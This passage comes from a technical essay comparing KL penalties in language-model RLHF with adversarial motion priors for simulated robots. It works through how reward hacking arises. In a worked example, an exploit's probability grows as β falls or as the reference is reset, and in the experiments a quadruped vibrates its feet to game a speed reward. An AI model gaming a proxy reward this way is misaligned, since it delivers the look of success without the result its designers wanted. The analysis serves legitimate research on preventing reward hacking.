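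Korbak and colleagues use this Bayesian reading to separate two ways training can go wrong. The target distribution $\pi^*$ may be a bad one, or the policy may fail to reach it. Reward hacking is a failure of the first kind. The reward serves as the evidence in Bayes' rule, so if it overrates an exploit, correct inference still produces a posterior that gives the exploit too much probability. In that case, a run that stops well short of $\pi^*$ may serve the designer better than one that reaches it.

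They also attribute the method's success more to the divergence than to reward maximisation, because some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work about as well.

### A worked example

Suppose a model can give one of two answers. The honest answer has a probability of 0.999 under the reference and earns a reward of 1. The exploit has a probability of 0.001 and earns 2. The formula multiplies the odds of the exploit, which start at 1 to 999, by $e^{(2-1)/\beta}$:

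| β | Factor on the exploit's odds | Probability of the exploit | KL divergence from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 0.51 |
| 0.145 | about 1,000 | about 50% | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 6.4 |

The two answers are equally likely when $e^{1/\beta}=999$, or β = 1/ln 999 ≈ 0.145. The policy is mostly honest above this value and mostly exploits below it. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 hardly changes the policy, but halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 turns the exploit from an occasional answer into the usual one.

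The exploit becomes the more likely answer when its advantage in reward exceeds β times the logarithm of the odds against it under the reference. Because of the logarithm, this threshold rises slowly as the exploit becomes rarer. At a β of 0.1, an exploit with a probability of one in a thousand needs an advantage of 0.69, and one a thousand times rarer needs 1.38, twice as much. A real model can also phrase the same exploit in many ways, and the probabilities of those phrasings under the reference add up.

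### Choosing β

Korbak and colleagues concede that their Bayesian reading gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β, so developers mostly find a value by trial. The simplest approach is to keep β fixed for the whole run. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) trained a model on mathematics in two stages, with a β of 0.001 in the first and 0.01 in the second. The larger penalty was meant to keep the model, which was already well trained by the second stage, from moving far. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used 0.04 in one set of baseline runs and 0.001 in another.

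These values are not directly comparable with the 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by ten, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. The effect of β also depends on whether the program sums the divergence over an answer or averages it over tokens.

A designer can avoid the problem of scale by choosing a divergence limit instead of a β. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) writes the objective as maximising the proxy reward while keeping the average divergence below a limit ε. Each limit corresponds to some β. In the worked example, a limit of about 0.5 nats gives the same policy as a β of 0.2. A program can aim for a target divergence by raising β when the measured divergence is above the target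 and lowering β when it is below.

A KL target in nats is easier to carry over from one reward to another. But it limits only how far the policy diverges from the reference, and that divergence can come from exploits as well as real improvements. In the example, a target of 0.5 nats allows the exploit 13% of the time.

A higher β also restrains some changes more than others. According to *ARMOR*, it sharply reduces the divergence that the penalty measures, but has much less effect on the divergence averaged over the reference's answers, which grows when the policy stops giving answers that are common under the reference.

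### A different limit: change per update

Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes another restriction that is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general training algorithm from 2017, limits how much the policy gains from changing in a single update. For each token, it calculates the ratio of the token's new probability to its probability under the policy that wrote the answers. Once this ratio leaves a narrow range, from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, moving further in the same direction brings no additional gain. (This ε is unrelated to the divergence limit above.) *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) explains that GRPO adopted the same rule and combines it with a KL penalty.

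PPO's rule compares the policy with the one from just before the update, so the comparison point moves during training. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the probability of an exploit grows by the full 20% at every update. Starting from 0.001, it passes one half after 35 updates, and no single update breaks the rule. A KL penalty toward a fixed reference depends on the policy's total divergence from that reference, so it also discourages large changes that build up over many small updates.

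A KL penalty can also limit how far each update moves the policy, as PPO does, if the reference is recent enough. The baseline runs with a β of 0.04 in *Target Policy Optimization* trained networks from scratch, so the penalty compared the policy with the snapshot that had just produced the training data. Without the penalty, the error rose during training. This is good evidence that the penalty stabilises training, but it doesn't show whether a penalty keeps a policy close to human behaviour.

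### What the reference policy contains

The reference policy is usually a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which need not come from people. Miao and colleagues fine-tuned their dialogue models on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and their summarisation models on Reddit posts with summaries written by people. A KL penalty toward a dialogue model therefore keeps the policy near an imitation of ChatGPT, and only a penalty toward a summarisation model directly keeps it near human answers.

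Some fine-tuning data comes from models already trained with reinforcement learning. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes this approach for agent tasks such as web search and software engineering. The developers trained the model with reinforcement learning until its progress levelled off, replaced the original fine-tuning examples with the trained model's own answers, fine-tuned a new model on these, and then resumed reinforcement learning. They did this to improve performance and did not use the fine-tuned model as an anchor. If such a model were used as the reference, the KL penalty would hold the policy near a model fine-tuned on text that an earlier proxy reward had helped to shape.

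### Moving the reference during training

In long runs with a fixed reference, the KL penalty grows as the policy improves and diverges from its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes training that stalls after a few hundred steps because the penalty outweighs the reward. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) avoids this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy and resetting the optimiser's internal state. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a similar approach for DeepSeek's reasoning model, which trained for thousands of steps. The policy could move far from the original reference in that time, and the developers updated the reference to balance exploration against stability.

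In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) reduced the reward for a correct answer as the reasoning before it grew longer. They worried that the policy would learn to stop early and forget how to reason, so they used a moving reference, penalizing divergence from a recent copy of the policy to keep it from changing too abruptly. They chose the penalty weight β and the interval between resets by trial, looking for the best accuracy.

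The closed-form solution shows that resetting the reference weakens the anchor to the original policy. Suppose that each round of training reaches its optimum before the next reset. The first round ends at a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. This policy becomes the new reference, so the second round multiplies by the same factor and ends at $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}$. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that after $i$ rounds, the optimum is the same as with a single penalty of β/$i$ toward the original reference.

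In the worked example, a β of 0.2 holds the exploit to 13% in the first round. After one reset, the second round takes it to 96%, the same share a β of 0.1 would have produced in a single round. Even with a β of 1, which looked safe, the exploit becomes the likelier answer in the seventh round. Each reset makes the current policy the new reference, so the KL penalty no longer applies to anything the policy has already learned, including exploits. After enough resets, a policy can stay near its reference and still be far from human text.

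The equivalence applies only to the optimum, and real rounds may stop before reaching it. In their summarisation experiments, Ackermann and colleagues found that no single weaker β matched the results of resets, and they attribute this to the path that training takes.

### Which developers keep the penalty

Ackermann and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that recent papers had abandoned the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, where a program checks the answer. They cited GLM-4.5 and Olmo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and argued that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. The developers' reports confirm that both omitted it, though their reasons differ slightly.

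*GLM-4.5* describes using GRPO without the KL term for reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science. It gives no reason for the omission, but it describes the rewards for such tasks as highly precise, since a program can often check whether an answer is correct. The training objective for agent tasks has no KL term either. The report does not specify whether a later stage, which includes a reward model trained on human preferences, used the penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on the next model, explains that its developers omitted the term to speed up improvement.

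*Olmo 3* (2025) calls omitting the KL penalty common practice and reports that it allows less restricted updates without leading to over-optimisation or unstable training. Xiaomi's *MiMo* (2025) similarly claims that removing the penalty lets the policy reach its full potential without making training less stable. This is a weaker claim than Olmo 3's, because a policy can exploit its reward even when training is stable. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), the report on a model for science and mathematics problems, gives a practical reason for the omission, which is that the policy and the reference did not fit in memory together on the two available graphics processors.

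Several of these decisions reflect the view that good reasoning may require leaving the reference. In 2025, Yu and colleagues removed the penalty from DAPO, a variant of GRPO, arguing that a large divergence need not be suppressed if it supports better reasoning. *Scaling Up RL* partly disputes this. It notes that the argument often concerns base models, which have had no supervised fine-tuning, and reports that the penalty was still useful for stability and variety when training started from a fine-tuned model. The paper also expects the penalty to reduce overfitting to spurious reward signals.

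*DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the penalty, with the corrected estimate, but reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in domains such as mathematics. Ackermann and colleagues also list Kimi, a model family from Moonshot AI, among the models whose developers kept the penalty for stability.

Without the KL penalty, the objective does not include the reference policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can lead to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it had before. The policy still starts from the fine-tuned model, and the survey of post-training methods notes that recipes without explicit regularisation rely on clipped updates and carefully selected training prompts for stability. These measures slow the policy's drift from its starting point but do not limit how far it can go. Ackermann and colleagues consider omitting the penalty riskier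 when the reward comes from a reward model or a language model acting as judge, because such rewards are easier to exploit than a program that checks a final answer.

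## Are the two constraints mathematically the same?

The KL penalty and the adversarial motion prior are different constraints. The KL penalty compares the policy's action probabilities with the reference's, while the motion prior compares a body's movements with recorded ones. The KL penalty also keeps growing as a policy concentrates on behaviour that is increasingly rare under the reference, but the loss of style reward under the motion prior soon reaches a ceiling. Part of the difference disappears when a language model writes a single answer to a single prompt, as in most training on human feedback.

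### Actions and the states they lead to

Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy's behaviour over time by its occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that it visits:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\{s_t=s,\;a_t=a\}\Big]$$

The term in curly brackets is 1 if the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, and 0 otherwise. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the distribution add up to 1. The occupancy measure determines a policy's average reward, which is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by how often the policy visits them.

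An adversarial motion prior constrains the distribution of consecutive state pairs that the policy produces, which is closely related to its occupancy measure. The discriminator uses pairs of states because the recordings contain no actions. A KL penalty constrains the policy's distribution over actions in a given state and includes no term for how unusual that state is.

The two are linked through the probability of a whole episode. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

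$$\pi(\tau)=P_0(s_0)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid x_t)$$

where τ is the episode, $P_0$ is the distribution of starting states, $P$ stands for the physics of the simulator and $x_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$. The policy and the reference act in the same simulator, so the physics terms cancel when one divides one probability by the other. The KL divergence between their episodes is then the sum of the divergences at each step:

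$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\tau)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\big)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_t)\big)\Big]$$

A policy that diverges by 0.01 nats per step therefore diverges by 10 nats over 1,000 steps. If the physics is deterministic, 10 nats is enough for a policy to do something in every episode that the reference does in one out of about 22,000 ($e^{10}$).

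The policies in AMP choose each joint's target from a normal distribution with a fixed spread σ. The KL divergence between two such distributions with centres δ apart is $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$, so a divergence of 0.01 nats corresponds to a shift of 0.14σ, which is too small to notice in a single action. If a body's position were simply the sum of its actions, a shift of that size at every step would add up to 141σ over 1,000 steps, or about 33 seconds at AMP's thirty steps a second. The random variation in the reference's summed actions would have a standard deviation of only about 32σ, so the body would end up about 4.5 standard deviations from where the reference would leave it on average.

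Laidlaw and colleagues show the same effect in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the policy gives insulin and its proxy reward includes the insulin's cost. A policy trained on this reward can stay close to the reference policy's action distribution, giving slightly less insulin at a time, while the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

A penalty on action probabilities limits this kind of drift. The sum of the action divergences over an episode is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the states that the two policies visit, because many different episodes can pass through the same states. But harmless and harmful changes with the same divergence are penalized equally. Ten nats may come from taking steps at slightly different moments, or from moving the body somewhere the reference never goes. Raising β until the penalty outweighs the reward from the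 harmful change will also suppress a lot of harmless variation.

The two constraints also differ once the body has reached an unusual state. Suppose a robot can earn extra task reward from a strange crouch, which it enters through one unusual joint command with a log-ratio of 5 nats. Suppose also that the reference policy would stay in the crouch if it started there. The KL penalty then deducts 5β once, however long the robot crouches. An adversarial prior reduces the style reward at every step of the crouch, because no recording contains it. In practice, the reference policy's behavior in the crouch is hard to predict, because a network's output is unreliable in states far from its training data.

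### One answer to one prompt

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in the usual setup for learning from human feedback, the KL and χ² divergences each have the same value whether one calculates them from actions or from occupancy measures, which also account for visited states. In this setup, a prompt arrives, the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. The model doesn't influence which prompts arrive, so if prompt $s$ arrives with probability $\mu_0(s)$, the occupancy measure of a prompt and answer is $\mu_0(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$. Dividing the policy's occupancy measure by the reference's cancels $\mu_0(s)$ and leaves the ratio of the two action probabilities. Both divergences depend only on such ratios.

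One can also treat each token as a separate action, with the text so far as the state. The two versions of the KL divergence still agree, although the proof no longer covers the χ² divergence. The proof requires that exactly one sequence of tokens leads to each text. The probability of reaching a text is then the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm in the KL divergence turns this product into the sum that training already calculates. A walking body can reach the same pose in many ways, so it does not meet the proof's condition. Laidlaw and colleagues expect few other environments to meet it.

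They also expect the two measures to separate when developers train language models on multi-turn conversations or tool use, as GLM-4.5's developers have since done with web search and software engineering. Whether the measures separate depends on what counts as the state. If the state is the full transcript, including the tools' replies, the KL versions still agree. A tool's reply to a given transcript is equally likely whichever policy wrote the transcript, so its probability cancels, as the physics did. The measures separate if the state is something in the outside world, such as the contents of a file system or a customer's account, because many different transcripts can lead to the same contents. A designer worried about deleted files cares about the state of the file system, which a KL penalty constrains only through the probabilities of the text.

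### What an ideal discriminator rewards

The ideal score behind the earlier table of style rewards follows from the discriminator's loss. For a particular transition, let $d_M$ be its density in the motion data and $d_\pi$ its density in the policy's behaviour. Without the gradient penalty, the discriminator's loss on this transition is

$$d_M\,(D-1)^2+d_\pi\,(D+1)^2$$

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to $D$ is zero, which gives

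$$D^*=\frac{d_M-d_\pi}{d_M+d_\pi}$$

Subtracting 1 gives $-2d_\pi/(d_M+d_\pi)$. Squaring this and putting it into the style reward, $1-0.25\,(D-1)^2$, gives

$$r^S=1-\left[\frac{d_\pi}{d_M+d_\pi}\right]^2$$

The fraction in brackets is the probability that a transition drawn from an equal mixture of recorded and simulated movement came from the policy. It is one half under perfect imitation and 1 for a movement that the data lack, which gives the rewards of 0.75 and 0 in the earlier table. When the style and task rewards have equal weights, an exploit outside the data has to make up this difference of 0.75 with extra task reward.

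### Is it a χ² divergence?

Peng and colleagues state that their least-squares loss minimises the Pearson χ² divergence between the recorded transitions and the policy's. They base this on a proof by Mao, Li and colleagues in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016). In their proof, the discriminator learns to output $a$ for generated images and $b$ for real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that score $c$. Mao and colleagues obtain the χ² divergence when $b-c=1$ and $b-a=2$. A later paper, *On the Effectiveness of Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), gives the same two conditions.

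AMP's labels are $a=-1$ and $b=1$, which satisfy the condition on $a$. The condition on $c$ requires the policy to aim for a score of 0. But AMP's style reward is highest at a score of 1, so $c$ is 1 and AMP does not meet the condition on $c$.

This mismatch matters less than it seems to. For arbitrary labels, with $p_d$ as the density of real images and $p_g$ as that of generated ones, the expression in the proof works out to

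$$2(b-c)^2-2(b-c)(b-a)+(b-a)^2\int\frac{p_g^2}{p_d+p_g}\,dx$$

The target $c$ appears only in the first two terms, which do not depend on the generator, so changing it from 0 to 1 adds a constant and does not change the best generator. Mao and colleagues also found that a target of 0 and a target equal to the real label gave similar results on images, though they used the labels 0 and 1 for the second version. AMP's factor of 0.25 makes its reward equivalent to that second version, because it corresponds to rescaling the score from [−1, 1] to [0, 1].

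Two other differences are more important. One is that the proof compares the generator with an equal mixture of the data and the generator's own output, rather than with the data alone, because it derives a χ² divergence between $p_d+p_g$ and $2p_g$. The ordinary χ² divergence of a policy from a reference is the average, over the policy's behaviour, of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, minus 1. It is infinite if the policy does anything that the reference never does. The mixture includes the policy's own behaviour, so the ratio to the mixture cannot exceed 2, and the divergence from the mixture cannot exceed 1.

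The other difference is a term that Mao and colleagues add to the generator's objective, an average over the real images. They argue that it changes nothing because it does not contain the generator. That is true while the discriminator stays fixed, but the ideal discriminator changes whenever the generator does. AMP's policy collects reward only for its own transitions, so its objective has no such term. With an ideal discriminator, the quantity that the style reward penalises is

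$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\left(\frac{d_\pi}{d_M+d_\pi}\right)^2\right]$$

This is still a legitimate measure of distance. With $u=d_\pi/d_M$, it is the average of $u^3/(1+u)^2$ over the recorded transitions. This function is convex, so the average is smallest, at 0.25, when $u$ is 1 everywhere, which is perfect imitation. But the measure is not a χ² divergence, and it cannot exceed 1. AMP's statement is best read as a loose description of where the loss comes from.

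The label could mislead someone comparing AMP with the work of Laidlaw and colleagues, who recommend a χ² divergence between occupancy measures. Their method also trains a discriminator, but uses it to estimate how many times more common a state-action pair is under the policy than under the reference. It then subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to that ratio, which has no upper limit.

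### How the price of deviation grows

The table shows how much a policy loses under each divergence on behaviour that it produces more often than the reference does. For the style reward, the loss is calculated with an ideal discriminator and measured from the 0.75 that perfect imitation earns, before any weights are applied.

| How many times as common under the policy as under the reference | Style reward lost (AMP) | KL price (nats) | χ² price |
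|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.75 | 13.8 | 999,999 |
| Absent from the reference | 0.75 | infinite | infinite |

The KL term is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and under the reference, so each further factor of ten adds 2.3 nats. If a policy always gives an answer that the reference would give one time in a million, its penalty is 13.8β. The χ² term is the ratio minus 1, which Laidlaw and colleagues describe as exponential growth in the log-ratio.

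When the policy produces a movement ten times as often as it appears in the recorded data, AMP's style reward for that movement has already lost more than three quarters of its value. Beyond a hundred times, almost none of the reward is left. The ideal discriminator therefore treats a recorded movement that the policy greatly overuses almost exactly like a movement that nobody recorded. As a result, the prior penalizes moderate departures from the data strongly, but its penalty barely increases as large departures grow.

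A bounded penalty works well if the task reward is bounded too. When the task reward runs from 0 to 1, a penalty of 0.75 offsets most of what any exploit could gain. If the task reward were raw speed, which is unbounded, a fast enough exploit would outweigh the style reward at any fixed weight. The KL penalty is unbounded, but it grows so slowly that a reward model's error can outgrow it, as happened with the exploit in the worked example when β fell to 0.1.

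The same formula shows how much AMP discourages a policy from copying only some of the recordings. If a policy reproduces only half of the recorded movements, each twice as often as in the data, its style reward falls from 0.75 to 0.56. With equal weights on the style and task rewards, dropping half of the movements increases the total reward if it raises the task reward by more than about 0.19 out of 1. If the policy keeps only a tenth of the movements, its style reward falls by 0.58. Dropping movements therefore reduces the style reward fairly little at first, which fits with the mode collapse that Peng and colleagues observed.

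These figures assume an ideal discriminator, which no training run produces and which would be useless for training. A five-second clip contains about 150 transitions at thirty steps a second. An ideal discriminator would give a score of −1 to every simulated transition that did not exactly repeat one of them, so the policy would have no style reward to learn from. The method works because the network is smooth, so movements close to a recorded one also score well. The gradient penalty makes the score flatter around the recordings. Because of the replay buffer, the discriminator also compares the data with a mixture of the policy's recent and older behaviour, not just its current behaviour. A small departure from the data therefore usually loses less reward than the formula implies.

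A KL penalty avoids these estimation problems because both networks output exact probabilities. But it compares the policy with a model of human text, while AMP roughly estimates how the policy differs from the recordings themselves.

### KL penalties on simulated bodies

Some researchers have trained simulated bodies with a KL penalty, so the two literatures do meet. Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, maximise

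$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\,\gamma^t\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference, which they call the default policy, and α does the work of β. If the episode lasts one step, this is the language model objective. If $\pi_0$ gives every action the same probability, the penalty turns into the entropy bonus that failed to keep Ziegler and colleagues' text coherent.

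The solution has the same form too. Tirumala and colleagues, who set the weight to 1, give the best policy as

$$\pi^*(a\mid x)=\pi_0(a\mid x)\,\exp\big(Q^*(x,a)-V^*(x)\big)$$

$Q^*$ is the expected reward from now on if the body takes action $a$, minus future penalties, and $V^*$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Unlike the exponent in the language model formula, this one includes later consequences. A joint command that brings no immediate reward can become much more likely if it leads to a state with high expected future reward, which is how small changes in action probabilities produce large changes in where the body goes.

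The reference in these papers starts out untrained and learns alongside the policy by imitating it, rather than from human data. If the reference received the same inputs as the policy, it would copy the policy and the penalty would disappear. Galashov and colleagues therefore hide some of the inputs from it, which is the information asymmetry of their title. For a walking body, they might let the reference observe joint angles and velocities but hide the location of the goal. The reference then learns the policy's average behavior across goals, which might be walking forward. The penalty applies whenever the goal makes the policy move differently from this average. Galashov and colleagues show that the penalty is an upper limit on how much information about the goal reaches the actions.

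Tirumala and colleagues tested such references, which they call behaviour priors, on several simulated bodies. One task had a humanoid with 21 degrees of freedom follow a moving target. In this task and two others with a four-legged "ant", training with a behaviour prior always worked better than training without one. Priors that received only part of the input did better than priors that received all of it, and for pure locomotion the best ones tended to receive only information about the body itself. When the humanoid's prior controlled the body on its own, the humanoid walked forward in various directions and sometimes turned sharply.

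They also plotted the KL divergence as the trained humanoid visited a series of targets. It stayed low while the humanoid walked towards a target, rose sharply when a new target appeared, and fell again as the humanoid settled into its new direction. A KL penalty can therefore barely affect ordinary walking while heavily penalising changes of direction. This is useful if the designer wants steady, reusable movement, but it would also penalise any quick change that the task requires.

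The prior's inputs affect what the policy learns. In another task, the ant had to push a box to one place and then walk to another. Completing either part earned 10 points, and completing both earned a bonus of 50. Many policies learned only to walk. The policy learned fastest with a prior that received information about the body and the box, because this prior already pushed the box around. Tirumala and colleagues point out that the same prior could be the wrong choice for a task that penalised touching the box.

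None of this tests whether a KL penalty prevents reward hacking. The tasks gave reward only for reaching goals, and the researchers measured how quickly the policies learned. A reference that learns from the policy can also learn its exploits. If a policy moved forward by vibrating its feet, the prior would learn that as the default way to move, and the penalty would not discourage it. Galashov and colleagues note that their objective "does not favor any particular behavior a priori". Such a reference is closer to the moving references in long language model training runs than to one trained on human data and then fixed.

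Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, review KL penalties in robotics more widely. The references they list include both policies and occupancy measures, so roboticists have applied the penalty to more than action probabilities. They warn that a poor reference can severely limit how good the policy becomes. Some teams let the permitted divergence grow during training to avoid this, but Rana and colleagues consider the right rate hard to choose. They also object that the penalty does little to keep a robot safe while it is learning. Their own method combines the policy's action with that of a hand-written controller, and gives the controller more influence in states where the policy is uncertain.

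### Turning recordings into a reference policy

A KL penalty toward recorded human movement would need a reference $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ that gives a probability for each joint command in each state. Motion capture contains no joint commands, so it provides no such reference. As Peng and colleagues note, this also rules out copying the actor's commands with ordinary supervised learning. Language models do not have this problem, because recorded text consists of the tokens that the model would have to choose.

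The missing commands have to come from a simulator. A designer would fit the clips to the simulated body, train a policy by reinforcement learning to track them, and record the joint commands it used in each state. A network trained to predict these commands could serve as the reference, but its probabilities would describe the tracking policy rather than the person in the recording. The reference would also include any quirks caused by the policy's reward or by flaws in the simulator. In states the policy never visited, the reference's probabilities would be extrapolations.

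Two systems from the earlier discussion of latent-space controllers come close to this. Zhu and colleagues' fighting characters use a low-level policy trained on motion capture. Their KL penalty applies to the high-level policy's codes, but it also limits divergence in joint commands. Tirumala and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two policies' actions is at most the divergence between their codes plus the divergence between their low-level policies. When both policies share a frozen low-level policy, the second term is zero, so the divergence in joint commands cannot exceed the divergence in codes.

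The other system is the ANYmal robot, although its designers did not describe their penalty as a KL divergence. If the robot's joint commands follow normal distributions with a fixed spread σ, the formula $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$ applies to them too, and the penalty on squared corrections is equivalent to a KL penalty. The listed weight of 0.1 would then correspond to a β of $0.2\sigma^2$. The reference here is the frozen policy, given the code the high-level policy has chosen.

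## Does human motion data stop simulated bodies from exploiting their reward, and at what cost?

In the experiments so far, motion data has stopped simulated bodies from exploiting an incomplete task reward, although the clearest of these experiments used recordings of a dog. The loss in task performance ranges from nothing to about half of the achievable score, depending mostly on whether the recordings contain the kinds of movement the task requires. Most of the researchers wanted natural-looking movement and were not trying to measure reward hacking, so much of the evidence comes from comparing their task scores with their measures of naturalness or energy use.

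### One robot, three rewards

Escontrela and colleagues trained a policy for the A1, a four-legged robot, to follow speed commands. Each command specified a forward speed between −1 and 2 metres per second, a sideways speed and a turning rate. The task reward was

$$r^G=w^v\exp\big(-\lVert v-v^*\rVert\big)+w^\omega\exp\big(-|\omega-\omega^*|\big)$$

where $v$ is the robot's horizontal velocity, ω is its turning rate, the asterisks mark the commanded values, and $w^v$ and $w^\omega$ are weights. Each exponential is 1 for a perfect match and shrinks toward 0 as the error grows.

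They trained policies with three different rewards:

- The task reward alone.
- The task reward plus a style reward from an adversarial motion prior. The 4.5 seconds of German Shepherd recordings showed the dog pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place. The style reward had a weight of 0.65 and the task reward 0.35.
- The task reward plus the 13 hand-written style terms, which came from another team's robot controller.

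They then measured how well each policy followed the commands and how much energy it used. For energy they used the cost of transport, a standard measure for comparing legged robots:

$$\text{cost of transport}=\frac{\sum_{\text{joints}}[\tau\dot\theta]^+}{W\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here τ is the joint torque, $\dot\theta$ is the joint speed, $W$ is the robot's weight, and the plus sign means that only positive motor work counts. A cost of 1 means that the motors do enough work to lift the robot one metre for every metre it travels. None of the three rewards included this quantity, so it can serve as a withheld measure of what the designers wanted, a gait that a real robot could use.

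| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, task reward alone | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Average speed, motion prior | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Average speed, hand-written terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Cost of transport, task reward alone | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| Cost of transport, motion prior | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Cost of transport, hand-written terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |

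The policy trained on the task reward alone followed the commands best, but it did so by vibrating its feet against the ground. At the slowest speed, it used 13 times as much energy per metre as the policy with the motion prior. This fits the informal definition of reward hacking, since the policy with the best proxy score did worst on energy use, the withheld measure. Escontrela and colleagues tested it only in simulation because they considered its movements too violent for the real robot.

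Adding the motion prior removed the vibration, but the robot fell slightly short of every commanded speed. At a commanded 1.6 metres per second, it averaged 1.52 with the prior and 1.61 with the task reward alone. Across the four speeds, the average error was 0.06 metres per second with the prior and 0.02 without it. The policy with hand-written terms also had an average error of 0.06, mostly from going too fast. Both methods of removing the exploit therefore reduced accuracy by about the same amount, so the loss may have little to do with using recordings.

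The robot used 26% to 47% more energy per metre when trained with the hand-written terms than with the motion prior. (The paper's text gives the maximum for the hand-written terms as 1.65, but its table gives 1.54.) Escontrela and colleagues attribute the difference to evolution, which gave dogs efficient ways of moving that the policy could learn from the clips. The robot also changed gait with speed, as dogs do, going from a pace to a canter when the command jumped from 1 to 2 metres per second. The evolutionary explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The 13 hand-written terms penalise torque only lightly, and a stronger energy penalty might have closed much of the gap.

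The clips did not show the dog moving at the tested speeds, so the policy had to depart from them to follow the commands. The style reward allowed this much departure while still preventing the vibration.

### What narrow recordings cost

A motion prior penalises any movement missing from the recordings, including ones the designer would welcome. Peng and colleagues showed how large this drawback can be by training a simulated humanoid to move in a commanded direction at a commanded speed between 1 and 5 metres per second. They kept the task reward the same and varied the human recordings used for the prior.

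| Recordings | Total length | Clips | Average task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, jogging and running | 434 s | 56 | 0.90 |
| Walking only | 230 s | 9 | 0.46 |
| Running only | 204 s | 47 | 0.63 |

The return is the total task reward in an episode, scaled from 0 (lowest possible) to 1 (highest possible). With the full set of clips, the character walked at about 1 metre per second, jogged at about 2.5 and ran at about 4.5. With walking clips alone it never ran, so it fell short of the faster commanded speeds, and with running clips alone it could not match the slower ones.

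The two narrow sets add up to the full set in length and clip count, so each narrow policy apparently trained on about half of the same material. The range of the recordings seems to matter more than the amount. Mu and colleagues trained a humanoid to match speeds between 1.2 and 6.8 metres per second using only three seconds of recordings, one clip each of walking, jogging and running. Their frozen prior, SMP, reached a return of 0.918, compared with 0.904 for the adversarial prior and 0.905 for training without any prior. The two studies used different tasks, so their returns aren't strictly comparable, but three seconds covering all the gaits evidently limited performance much less than nearly four minutes of walking did.

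The character with only walking clips could presumably have learned to run, and at the fastest commands running might have increased its total reward. Peng and colleagues weighted the task and style rewards equally, so abandoning the recorded movements would lose the policy at most 0.375 in weighted style reward. An accurate run could earn up to 0.5 from the task, while a walk would earn little. A likely reason the policies still walked is that early attempts at running are clumsy and lose style reward before they gain any speed. If so, a prior can prevent a policy from finding a behaviour that would have increased its total reward.

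The choice of style affected other tasks too. Peng and colleagues trained characters to reach a target location and to dribble a football, once with the full set of walking and running clips and once with a single 18-second clip of a zombie-like shamble. With the shamble, the return fell from 0.63 to 0.50 for reaching the target and from 0.78 to 0.60 for dribbling. The shamble did not hurt performance when the character only had to move in a commanded direction at a fixed 1 metre per second, a speed that a shamble can reach, and the return was 0.94.

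A prior still allows some movements that nobody recorded. When Peng and colleagues added clips of people getting up from the ground, the character learned to recover from falls. If it fell forward, it tucked into a roll to stand up sooner, which none of the clips showed. The discriminator compares only pairs of consecutive states, so the prior allowed a roll made up of short movements that resembled recorded ones.

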